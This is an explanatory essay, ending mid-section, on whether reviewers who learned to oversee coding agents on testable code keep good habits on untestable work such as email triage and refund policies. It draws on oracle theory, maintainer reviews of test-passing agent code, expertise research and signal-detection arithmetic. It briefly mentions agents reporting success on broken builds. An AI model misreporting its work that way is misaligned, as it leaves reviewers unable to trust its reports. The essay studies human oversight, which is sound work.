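# Do Oversight Habits Formed on Testable Code Transfer to Tasks Without Ground Truth?

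## What a test tells a reviewer, and what is missing without one

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and takes actions, such as running commands, on a developer's behalf. The reviewer is the person who supervises it and accepts, corrects or rejects its work. Reviewers of coding agents learn the job on software, where compilers and automated tests expose many mistakes within minutes. Companies now also give these agents work such as sorting customer requests and drafting policies, where mistakes surface late or never. Often the same people review this work.

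Reviewers form oversight habits, which are routine ways of deciding what to check, how hard to check it and when to accept it. Whether habits formed on testable code make a reviewer better or worse at reviewing tasks without ground truth is an open question. Psychologists call the effect of learning in one setting on performance in another "transfer". Transfer is near when the settings are alike, far when they differ, and negative when the earlier learning does harm.

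### One reviewer, three pieces of work

For example, a reviewer at an online shop might be checking her agent's change to the checkout, which stops customers from combining two discount codes. The test suite runs for four minutes and two tests fail, each reporting a line number, the expected price and the price the code produced. The agent fixes the fault, the tests pass, and she skims the change and approves it. The tests gave her quick, exact information about the fault before any customer saw the page.

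After lunch she looks over 200 customer emails that the same agent has sorted into queues. The sorting looks sensible, but the agent has put a report of an overheating kettle under general enquiries, and no failing test alerts her to the mistake. The customer may write again, or a colleague in another team may move the ticket nine days later, but she probably won't hear about it. The customer may also just throw the kettle away, in which case nobody learns of the mistake.

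Her last item is a draft refund policy that reads well. She can look up the legal deadline it cites and redo the arithmetic in its worked example, but she has no similar way to check whether it is fair to a customer whose parcel went to a neighbour. The shop might learn of a problem from a complaint next year, and even then two managers could disagree about whether the draft was wrong.

In the afternoon she lacks outcome feedback, which is information, after a decision, about whether it was right. For the emails, this feedback exists in principle, but it arrives late and goes mostly to other people. Parts of the policy may have no ground truth, meaning no accepted right answer to check the draft against. The shop is invented, but real support and policy work has produced failures of both kinds.

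### The test oracle problem

This difficulty also arises within software, and testers faced it long before AI agents. A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, such as a test suite. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs a source confirming that 1900 was not a leap year, which is easy to find. The oracle problem is that for most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and determining them by hand takes a lot of work.

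Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put it formally. A test oracle D is a partial function from test activities (something done to the program, and the response) to true or false. It is partial because it may give no verdict on some of them. Ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that covers every case and is always right. Then:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts really is correct.
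- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

In general, no real oracle is both sound and complete. An unsound oracle lets bad code pass, and an incomplete one fails good code. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first mistake a "miss" and the second a "false alarm". Barr and colleagues add that nobody can know the ground truth, G, except in trivial cases. So when people say that code has ground truth, they usually mean only that it has a set of checks the team has agreed to accept.

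When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a human who knows the informal expectations and norms. The reviewer was in that position all afternoon. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that a software system has a single true oracle, because engineers and users may disagree about what counts as correct. The problem is worse for a refund policy, since customers and the finance department want different things from it.

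### A scale of testability

Sorting tasks into two boxes, testable and untestable, would hide most of what matters here. The pieces of one job can sit far apart:

| Item under review | What can expose a mistake | When | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type error in code | Compiler | Seconds | Reviewer and agent |
| Behaviour that a test covers | Failing test | Minutes | Reviewer and agent |
| Behaviour that no test covers | Close reading, or a bug report | Days to never | Often users first |
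| Code that is hard to maintain | Trouble with a later change | Months | A later developer |
| Citation or sum in a policy | Looking it up, redoing it | Minutes, if anyone tries | Reviewer |
| Triage label | Reopened ticket, escalation | Days or weeks, if at all | Customer, support staff |
| Fairness or fitness of a policy | Complaints, disputes | Months to never | Customers, managers |

Reopened tickets and escalations are only proxies for whether the agent handled a ticket correctly. A ticket can stay closed because the agent sent it to the right place or because the customer gave up, and an angry customer may escalate a ticket that the agent handled properly. For a better measure, a reviewer can label 50 randomly chosen emails without looking at the agent's labels, then count the disagreements. That takes time, and checking is already time-consuming on code. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study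 in which it took up 22.4% of session time.

The citations and sums are the parts of the policy draft that a reviewer can verify, and after checking them she may mistakenly feel that she has reviewed the whole draft.

### Code is only partly testable

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 is the clearest demonstration that a passing test leaves much unsettled, though it is now out of date as a measure of AI ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. For each task, METR had tests written by the original human author, which the agent never saw. The agent passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

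METR then read 15 of the submissions in full and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) as it stood. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a human had needed for the whole task.

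Four submissions is a very small sample. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR's reviewers were not maintainers of either project. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed much of this. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

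The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled its results by that figure to avoid counting the reviewers' inconsistency against the AI, and still found maintainers' acceptance about 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so they were mostly disagreeing about finishing touches, and they worked without their usual automated tools. Even so, with no test to decide the matter, they rejected about a third of the work their own projects had once accepted, so reviewing code already resembles reviewing a policy on the questions that tests don't settle.

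Models have improved since. In June 2026 Cognition, which sells a coding agent, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks. By October the best score was 54.6% on a revised version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, and Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The scores will keep changing, but the way the benchmark divides the grading is likely to last longer. Tests check behaviour, and shell commands check the build and the style rules. Another script runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. There is no such script for readability and design, which a language model grades against written criteria.

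Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some of the tests require details that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions fail. Others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Barr and colleagues would call the first kind of test incomplete and the second unsound. A reviewer who sees only pass or fail can't tell either kind from a good test.

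Agents now write tests as well. A test derived from existing code treats that code's behaviour as correct, so, as Mughal and Bilal point out, it catches later changes but misses any bug already present. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, found that the tests in most of the merged fixes also pass on the unfixed code. Such a test may show that the fix broke nothing, but it doesn't show that the software got faster.

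Many people who supervise AI on code rarely use tests. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of their checking mention running the code to see that it works, and 2.8% mention a test suite. Running the code can leave many faults hidden. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught the faults that survived a working demo, including a fix that silently disabled input validation. So someone with "experience with testable code" may have spent years reading code carefully or just checking that the program starts.

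### What a reviewer might carry over

The parts of an oversight habit may travel separately, so it helps to pull them apart.

- Beliefs about the AI. After months of good code the reviewer thinks her agent reliable. The part of that belief which she brings to the emails is the carry-over. Calibration is the match between how reliable she thinks the agent is and how reliable it is. If she leans on it more than its accuracy at sorting emails justifies, that is overtrust.
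- Checking routines, such as reading every changed line or drawing a sample. Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants is automation complacency. Routines need not follow beliefs. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users and found no detectable correlation between trusting the answers and double-checking them (r = .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to .17). These are single survey questions put to a young, technical group, so a weak link could still exist, but a reviewer could plainly keep her routine while her trust rises, or the reverse.
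- Skill at spotting errors, or sensitivity. In signal detection theory this is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of flawed items that a reviewer rejects, F is the share of sound items that she rejects by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives 0. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers judge machine-written assertions, which are short statements of what must hold in a program. They judged 74% of the correct ones accurately and 49% of the incorrect ones. Read as plain yes-or-no verdicts, that makes H 0.49 and F 0.26, and d′ about 0.6, which is poor, and this was on home ground.
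- Thresholds: how strong the signs of a flaw must be before she objects. A reviewer can lower her threshold and reject more of everything, so that H and F rise together and d′ stays put. On code, a failing test is a strong sign that costs nothing to obtain. Someone used to that may wait for an equally strong sign in a policy draft, where the best she'll ever get is unease about a clause.
- Awareness of her own limits. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked programmers how sure they were that their finished code met the requirements. Among 43 cases in which they had failed to fix a planted error (a known mistake that the researchers had put there), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34.

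Automation bias refers to errors that people make by relying on an automated aid. The reviewer makes an omission error if she overlooks the kettle email because the agent didn't flag it, and a commission error if she moves a correctly filed ticket to the wrong queue because the agent recommended it. Neither label identifies the cause. She might have missed the kettle email because she trusted the agent too much, or she might have opened it and not recognised it as a safety report, and a remedy for one problem would do little for the other.

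### Discipline or dependence

One view is that coding teaches people to verify work, because they see tidy, confident work turn out to be wrong more often than people in most other jobs do. Someone who has repeatedly watched an agent report success on a broken build should learn to ask what would show that output is wrong, rather than accept it because it looks right. Given 200 sorted emails, she would label a sample herself. She would try the refund policy on five awkward cases from last year. Testers have worked for decades with partial oracles, which can catch only some errors, so on this view a missing test suite is a familiar problem.

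The rival view is that coding teaches reviewers to rely on test results, which they won't have on other tasks. Approving code because it passes is sensible while the tests catch most errors, and in records of real use, people approve more of their agents' code as they gain experience. They may keep approving as readily when there are no tests. A reviewer may also misjudge the agent's accuracy, because she has only seen work that had already been through the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets 20 changes in 100 wrong at first, and that it repairs the 18 that the tests catch. She sees 2 flawed changes in 100 and credits the agent with 98% accuracy, when its accuracy without the tests is 80%. If it also sorts emails with 80% accuracy, she faces ten times the errors she expects, with no tests to catch them.

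How a reviewer handles work without tests probably depends a lot on whether she used to judge code before testing it. If she reads a change, makes up her mind and then runs the tests, they check her judgement every time. If she runs the tests first, she already has the answer and little reason to form a judgement. Both kinds of reviewer would call themselves experienced, but they may well differ in how they review a policy draft.

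The closest experiment, by Dissanayake and colleagues, offers some evidence for each side. Its 36 participants, all with at least basic Python, completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed the visible checks, or contained a planted error that the checks missed (a silent error). The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example.

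After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The discipline view predicts this rise, though practice may explain some of it. The results by task order are evidence against that view. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result holds up, a single success is enough to undo the vigilance, but only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

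Skill in Python predicted who fixed the silent errors, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. This is a reason to doubt that oversight habits alone are enough for a task like handling refunds, which a good programmer may know very little about.

All of this evidence comes from Python tasks. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether people who learned to review on testable code do better than a comparison group on work without ground truth. Part of the reason is that the results would be hard to score. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming partly because they could score the results objectively. If a researcher studied reviews of refund policies instead, neither the researcher nor the reviewers would have an answer key.

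## What theories of expertise and learning predict

Nobody has run an experiment on whether these oversight habits transfer, but psychologists have studied for more than a century what kind of experience makes a person skilled and how much of that skill carries over to a different task. Their theories make fairly specific predictions about which habits will help and which will hurt a reviewer who moves from code to policy drafts, though they don't give a single overall answer.

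### What experience has to supply

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared their views on intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had long run experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had long studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the expert recalls the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify infants with a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but interviewers later drew out the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

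Skill of this kind requires an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have a chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Outcomes can be uncertain, as in poker, where good bets pay off in the long run even though many of them lose.

Testable code meets both conditions fairly well. A change to date-parsing code that doesn't mention time zones is a recognisable sign of trouble. A busy reviewer sees many such changes in a year, and she often learns from the tests the same day whether she was right to worry.

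A refund policy probably contains some valid cues, but its reviewer gets no feedback on them. For example, a clause that promises a refund "within a reasonable time" is likely to cause arguments, and an experienced complaints handler could name a dozen more like it. Somebody could supply the missing feedback from old policies whose disputes are on file. Predicting whether customers will still think the policy fair in three years may be more like the long-term political forecasts in which, as Kahneman and Klein recount, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. If there are no valid cues to learn, more practice will make the reviewer more confident but no more accurate.

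She can't tell from her confidence which case she is in. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than on how good it is, and that correct intuitions don't feel any different from incorrect ones. Drafts from a language model are usually very consistent, so she may feel confident in one even when it is wrong.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had reached a similar view by asking why studies of experts disagreed so much. Researchers had found real skill in livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, but poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a suitable task. Someone with the first four can still fail if the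 task is unsuitable. Suitable tasks are repetitive and predictable, can be broken into parts, and come with feedback and decision aids. They also tend to concern things rather than human behaviour.

Most code review meets Shanteau's conditions for developing expertise, while writing a refund policy meets hardly any of them. Customer triage falls in between. A reviewer sees hundreds of similar emails, but she has to judge what people mean and seldom learns how a case ended. On Shanteau's account, she could become good at triage if someone told her the outcomes.

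One of Shanteau's conditions is a reason to doubt the value of experience with coding agents too. Experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, and an agent changes whenever its developer releases a new model. A reviewer who has learned where one model goes wrong may be watching for mistakes that its successor no longer makes.

### Good at one task and poor at the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. In their example, an auditor who is expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (money that customers owe) may do much less well with "soft" data such as indications of fraud.

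The example of accounts and fraud is weaker support for an analogy with code and policy than it looks, because Kahneman and Klein support it only with a personal communication from Shanteau in February 2009. Two papers on auditing are consistent with it but don't settle the matter, since neither compares the same auditors on hard and soft data. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that people are unlikely to naturally learn enough for expert performance in many accounting tasks, partly because of the tasks themselves. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, stressed knowledge of the particular task.

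Weather forecasting is a better-supported example because Kahneman and Klein cite a published study, which found that forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, conclude that researchers should assess expertise task by task. If they are right, the description "experienced reviewer" is incomplete unless it names the task, and a company that picks its policy reviewers by their record on code is guessing that their skill will transfer.

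A fractionated expert does little harm if she knows where her skill ends. The weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists whom Klein studied typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people their limits. Software engineers have at least standard methods and clear feedback. One could therefore predict that a reviewer trained on code will be quick to say that someone who knows consumer law should read the refund policy.

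Kahneman was thinking of finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. Plentiful feedback on their short-term judgements builds their confidence, and the late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones does little to correct it. A reviewer who handles both code and policy gets a similar mixture. The evidence so far favours Kahneman's prediction, since the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested were usually confident in code that still contained a planted error. If they misjudge their limits in Python, where feedback is good, they are unlikely to know them better in policy. The reviewer may also have no one else to pass the draft to.

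### Kind preparation for code, wicked preparation for policy

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue before giving his forecast, and his forecasts always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Long experience and prompt feedback therefore misled him about his skill at diagnosis.

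Hogarth had earlier called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The 2015 article compares the setting where a person learns (L) with the target setting where she applies the lesson (T), and calls the environment kind if both contain the same information, apart from random error. Whether an environment is kind therefore depends on the target, so two years of reviewing code can prepare someone well for reviewing the next code change but poorly for reviewing a refund policy.

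Hogarth and colleagues illustrate the mismatches with a personnel manager who hires people by their test scores. Each has a counterpart in reviewing:

- L lacks some of what is in T. The manager never sees how low scorers would have done, because the firm didn't hire them. A reviewer who reads code only after the tests have weeded out the failures has the same gap, and judges her agent by the survivors.
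- T covers only part of L. The best candidates stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice. A reviewer may know that her agent sorts emails well overall, and not realise that a simple filter now handles the easy ones and leaves the agent with the rest.
- L and T overlap only in part, because the manager's own actions have changed the results. The people she hires get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is. A reviewer who objects to a draft starts a discussion about it, whereas a draft that she approves goes out and may never get a second look. She learns most about the drafts she already doubted.
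- L and T have nothing in common, as when the manager hires people for their looks. On code, a consistent style may go with careful work. In a policy that a language model wrote, tidy headings are no evidence that the terms are fair.

People tend to assume that the setting where they learned matches the setting where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and colleagues consider this partly excusable, because even someone who knows that observations are missing has no agreed way to correct for them. They add that a larger sample may not help when the mismatch is systematic. A reviewer who has seen ten thousand filtered code changes would then have much the same blind spot as one who has seen a hundred, and would probably be more confident.

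The framework classifies situations but doesn't measure how much damage each type does. It does suggest deliberately building a kind environment as a remedy. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched the results of a simulated random process one at a time gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A simulation of customers' reactions to a refund policy would be much harder to build, and it would be only as good as its assumptions about customers.

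### Which parts of a habit travel

The hope that coding makes people careful in general is similar to an older idea called "formal discipline", which held that hard subjects such as Latin strengthen attention and learning generally. According to *Rethinking transfer*, many educators believed this around 1900. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested it in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, using a task much like reviewing. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s. Before and after the practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals.

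In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, practice made participants better at finding e and s, but much of the gain disappeared when the letters changed. Among the new pairs, accuracy rose most for those that shared a letter with the practised pair, such as s and p, and appeared on the same style of page. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share components, which they called identical elements, such as looking for an s or moving the eyes down a narrow column.

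In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, speed carried over more readily than accuracy, and accuracy sometimes fell. After about 250 minutes of practice at finding English verbs, one participant found them faster and with half the errors. On other parts of speech, the same person became slightly faster, but errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments rough and warned readers not to take individual records too seriously. Eight people who had no practice between the two tests also got faster and missed more the second time, so practice can't explain all of the gain in speed or the rise in errors. Still, a reviewer who has learned to review code changes quickly may well also review policy drafts quickly and miss more problems.

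The theory of identical elements also gives grounds for optimism, because code and policy share some elements. Both have terms that the author must define once and use consistently, and rules whose exceptions can conflict. A programmer who habitually asks what happens when a list is empty may ask what happens when a customer returns half an order, or when the parcel went to a neighbour. She may also know that she tends to approve too much late in the day, which is useful whatever she is reviewing. But reviewing a refund policy doesn't draw on her knowledge of Python, and there is no test suite to run.

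Other psychologists held that people can also transfer a principle if they have understood it and not just drilled it. Programmers have a suitable principle, which is to look for a case that would show the work to be wrong. But *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, points out that students often learn a concept and then don't realise that it applies in a new context. A reviewer might hunt for edge cases in the checkout code and never think of doing so with the policy, because it looks like writing. If so, a one-line prompt to try the draft policy on five awkward customers might help more than another year of experience.

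Barnett and Ceci argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) that the debate over how far learning transfers has made little progress because researchers used one term for different kinds of transfer. They describe transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what a person learned: how specific the skill is, what change in performance counts as success, and whether the person must remember to use the skill without being prompted. The other six concern how much the new context differs from the old one in field of knowledge, physical place, time, purpose, social setting and medium.

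By these measures, the move from code to policy is short in most respects. The reviewer sits at the same desk on the same afternoon and reads text from the same agent for the same employer. Only the field of knowledge is very different. Because so much is familiar, she could carry on as before even though the knowledge she needs to judge the work well has changed. Barnett and Ceci don't make this prediction, and they say that researchers have yet to test the critical conditions for many key questions. They also think it misguided to look for one overall figure for far transfer, so it is more useful to ask how far each part of an oversight habit transfers. Later experiments have measured some of this for trained skills.

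People who work with code may also do well because they are used to writing a rule down and applying it the same way every time, and consistency matters a lot where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from giving the same answer to the same case. A formula needs a reliable, measurable outcome and a supply of similar cases, so one could help with triage if the company tracks what happens to its tickets. It would help less with a refund policy that the company rewrites every few years. For that, Kahneman and Klein suggest a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member takes two minutes to write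 down why. A premortem doesn't require a known right answer, and a tester would find it familiar.

### A threshold carried from code to policy

The predictions so far give the direction in which a habit might lead a reviewer, but not the size of the effect. Signal detection theory can quantify one part of the habit, the threshold. In the standard model, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, an observer receives evidence that varies at random, following one bell curve when there is something to find and another, equally wide, when there is nothing. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The threshold is the level of evidence above which the observer reports finding something, and it can move with the payoffs.

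*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* explains the payoffs with the example of a person who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. The person loses something by cycling in the rain or by driving on a dry day. A reviewer faces the same kind of choice between approving and objecting.

The numbers in this example are invented. Missing a flaw carries a penalty of 5, and objecting to sound work carries a penalty of 1. Of the code changes that have passed their tests, 5% are flawed, and the reviewer's d′ is 2. Of the policy drafts, 25% are flawed, and her d′ is 1.

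Let p be the share of items that are flawed, M the cost of a miss and N the cost of a needless objection. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often signs of this strength appear in flawed work than in sound work. Then:

- After she has read the item, the odds that it is flawed are L × p/(1 − p).
- Objecting is cheaper on average than approving when L × p × M > (1 − p) × N.
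- So she should object when L is above β = (1 − p)N / (pM).

For code, β = (0.95 × 1)/(0.05 × 5) = 3.8. She should object only when the evidence favours a flaw by at least 3.8 to 1. For policy drafts, β = (0.75 × 1)/(0.25 × 5) = 0.6. Flaws are so common in these drafts that she should object even when the evidence slightly favours the draft being sound.

To find what each rule costs, put the strength of the signs on a scale x, where sound work averages 0, flawed work averages d′ and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then L = exp(d′x − d′²/2), and objecting when L is above β is the same as objecting when x is above c = (ln β)/d′ + d′/2. With Φ for the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point:

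- the share of flawed items that she catches is H = Φ(d′ − c);
- the share of sound items that she rejects is F = Φ(−c);
- the cost per 100 items is 100 × [pM(1 − H) + (1 − p)NF].

| Per 100 items | Code, best rule | Drafts, best rule | Drafts, rule from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Objects when L is above | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Cut-off c | 1.67 | −0.01 | 1.84 |
| Share of flaws caught (H) | 63% | 84% | 20% |
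| Share of sound items rejected (F) | 4.8% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Flaws missed | 1.8 | 3.9 | 20.0 |
| Needless objections | 4.5 | 37.8 | 2.5 |
| Total cost | 14 | 57 | 102 |

She nearly doubles the cost of reviewing the drafts by keeping the rule that worked well on code. Sending back every draft unread would cost less, at 75. Her reviewing is only slightly better than approving every draft, which would cost 125.

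The table also shows why she might resist the better rule. Under it, she would object to 59 drafts in 100 and be wrong about 38 of them, and her colleagues would call her obstructive. With the rule from code, she objects to only seven or eight drafts in 100 and is right about two-thirds of the time. Anyone who rates reviewers by how often their objections hold up would therefore prefer the rule from code, even though it is worse overall.

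The figure of 2 for her sensitivity on code is high, given that Kaufman and Murali's programmers managed about 0.6 on machine-written assertions. It doesn't affect the last two columns, because the formula for β doesn't include d′. But if her sensitivity on the drafts were also 0.6, the best rule would cost 69 and the rule from code 122, and she would catch fewer than one flaw in 25.

Now suppose that 5% of the drafts are flawed, the same rate as for the code. The best β for drafts is then also 3.8, so the rule from code is exactly right. Because flaws in policy are harder for her to see, she still misses 4 of the 5 and objects needlessly 3 times, for a cost of 23, compared with 25 for approving everything. No other threshold would serve her better, and only more skill or information would help. The whole gap between 57 and 102 therefore comes from her using a threshold that suits a 5% flaw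 rate on work with a 25% flaw rate. A difference in costs would have a similar effect. If both flaw rates were 5% but a miss in a policy cost 25, the best β for drafts would fall to 0.76.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. A reviewer who expects 25% of drafts to be flawed when only 5% are will object to about half of all drafts, resulting in a loss of 52 when 23 was possible.

Her cost on the drafts therefore depends heavily on which flaw rate she learned on code. Suppose she used to read the agent's changes before the tests ran, and found one in five wrong. If she applies that rate to the drafts, β is 0.8 and her cost is 59, close to the minimum. So both views of coding experience can be right about different people, depending on whether they saw the agent's work before or after the tests. Experimenters have measured whether people carry such estimates from one task to another.

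The example assumes that the reviewer had the best possible threshold on code, but people rarely do. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, participants learned to sort items into two categories, one more common than the other. The best threshold (β) was 3. Participants moved towards it but averaged only 1.34 if they had answered during training and 1.15 if they had just observed. If the reviewer had learned a threshold of 1.34 on code, she would lose 68 instead of 102 by carrying it over, so her poor learning in the first setting would partly protect her in the second.

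### Why the reviewer may never find out

People learn thresholds from results, so a reviewer with a bad threshold should notice that things are going wrong and adjust it. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, for example, deals with experiments in which the only feedback is a reward for answering correctly. On policy drafts, such rewards are late or absent, and the feedback she does get can mislead her.

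Using the rule from code, the reviewer catches 20% of the 25 flawed drafts, which is 5. Suppose her colleagues discuss each of her objections and agree with those 5. She now knows of 5 flawed drafts among the 100 she has read, so the flaw rate appears to be 5%, as she expected from code. The other 20 flawed drafts have gone out with her approval. Unless customers complain soon and someone tells her, she has every reason to think her old belief was right.

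The exact match is a coincidence, but other numbers would cause the same problem. The flaw rate she sees is pH, the true rate (p) times the share of flaws she catches (H). With H at 20%, a true rate of 15% would look like 3%, and a true rate of 40% would look like 8%. Neither would alarm someone who expected 5%. The effect gets worse as her skill falls. With a d′ of 0.6, she would find fewer than 1 flaw per 100 drafts and might conclude that the agent is better at policy than at code.

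A careful statistician in her place might be suspicious of finding 5 flaws in 100 drafts, because she should have caught about 1 if only 5% of the drafts were flawed and her d′ were 1. That reasoning requires knowing how many flaws she misses, which she can't learn from her own objections. She could learn it from planted errors, because whoever planted them knows how many there were.

She could also ask people who know the subject to review 20 drafts picked at random, whether or not she had objected to them. If a quarter of all drafts are flawed, a sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of containing fewer than two flawed drafts, so even this small check would probably expose the mistake. It would work only for flaws that the reviewers could find and agree on.

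## Experiments on whether trust in an AI carries over between tasks

A threshold learned on code causes harm when the reviewer also carries over her belief about how often the agent is wrong. Several experiments have measured this carry-over, though none used code and policy drafts. People do seem to carry over some of the belief, but it is less clear how much, or whether they are wrong to do so.

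### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this carryover most directly, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 American adults use one simulated AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a one-day trip and answer questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did the three tasks in random order, with ten trials per task.

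Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to answer correctly. On every trial they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the right one, and gave a new rating. The researchers could therefore compare a person's closing belief in one task with her starting belief in the next. Their regression was:

starting belief = β × (closing belief in the previous task) + task + position + person

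The task and position terms account for any general tendency to expect more of the assistant in some cases, such as on pictures or in the last task of the session. The person term accounts for some people being more optimistic than others throughout. The coefficient β measures the remaining carry-over between tasks. It would be 0 if people started afresh each time and 1 if they carried over the whole difference. The estimate was 0.296, with a standard error of 0.043, so a closing belief 10 points higher on one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next.

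That figure is probably too high as a measure of what experience does to people. Someone who thinks well of AI in general gives high ratings before and after every task, and the person term only partly corrects for this. General attitudes mattered a lot here: each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Biswas and colleagues also ran other versions of the regression, and the answers differ widely:

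| Predictor of the starting belief | Change per 10 points |
|---|---|
| Previous closing belief, main model | 3.0 |
| Previous closing belief, simple pooled regression | 4.3 |
| Previous closing belief, each person compared only with herself | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task | 0.9 |

Comparing each participant only with herself removes the effect of stable differences in optimism, and nearly all of the carry-over disappears. But this comparison has only two observations per person and is probably biased downwards. A participant who happens to start her second task with a high rating will tend to finish it with a high one too, and her next starting rating will then look low by comparison.

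The last row is the best evidence that experience causes carry-over, because the order of the tasks was random. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% right started the next task with beliefs roughly 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right. The type of task may have contributed, since the 90% task was always the picture task. If beliefs at the end of those two tasks differed by 30 points, which is a guess, the carry-over would be a little under 0.2.

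Participants also had almost no idea which tasks the assistant would be bad at. In a regression that controls for the previous closing belief, their starting beliefs for the three tasks differ by less than 3 points, although the assistant's accuracy differed by 60 points.

### Slow correction, and what belief does to delegation

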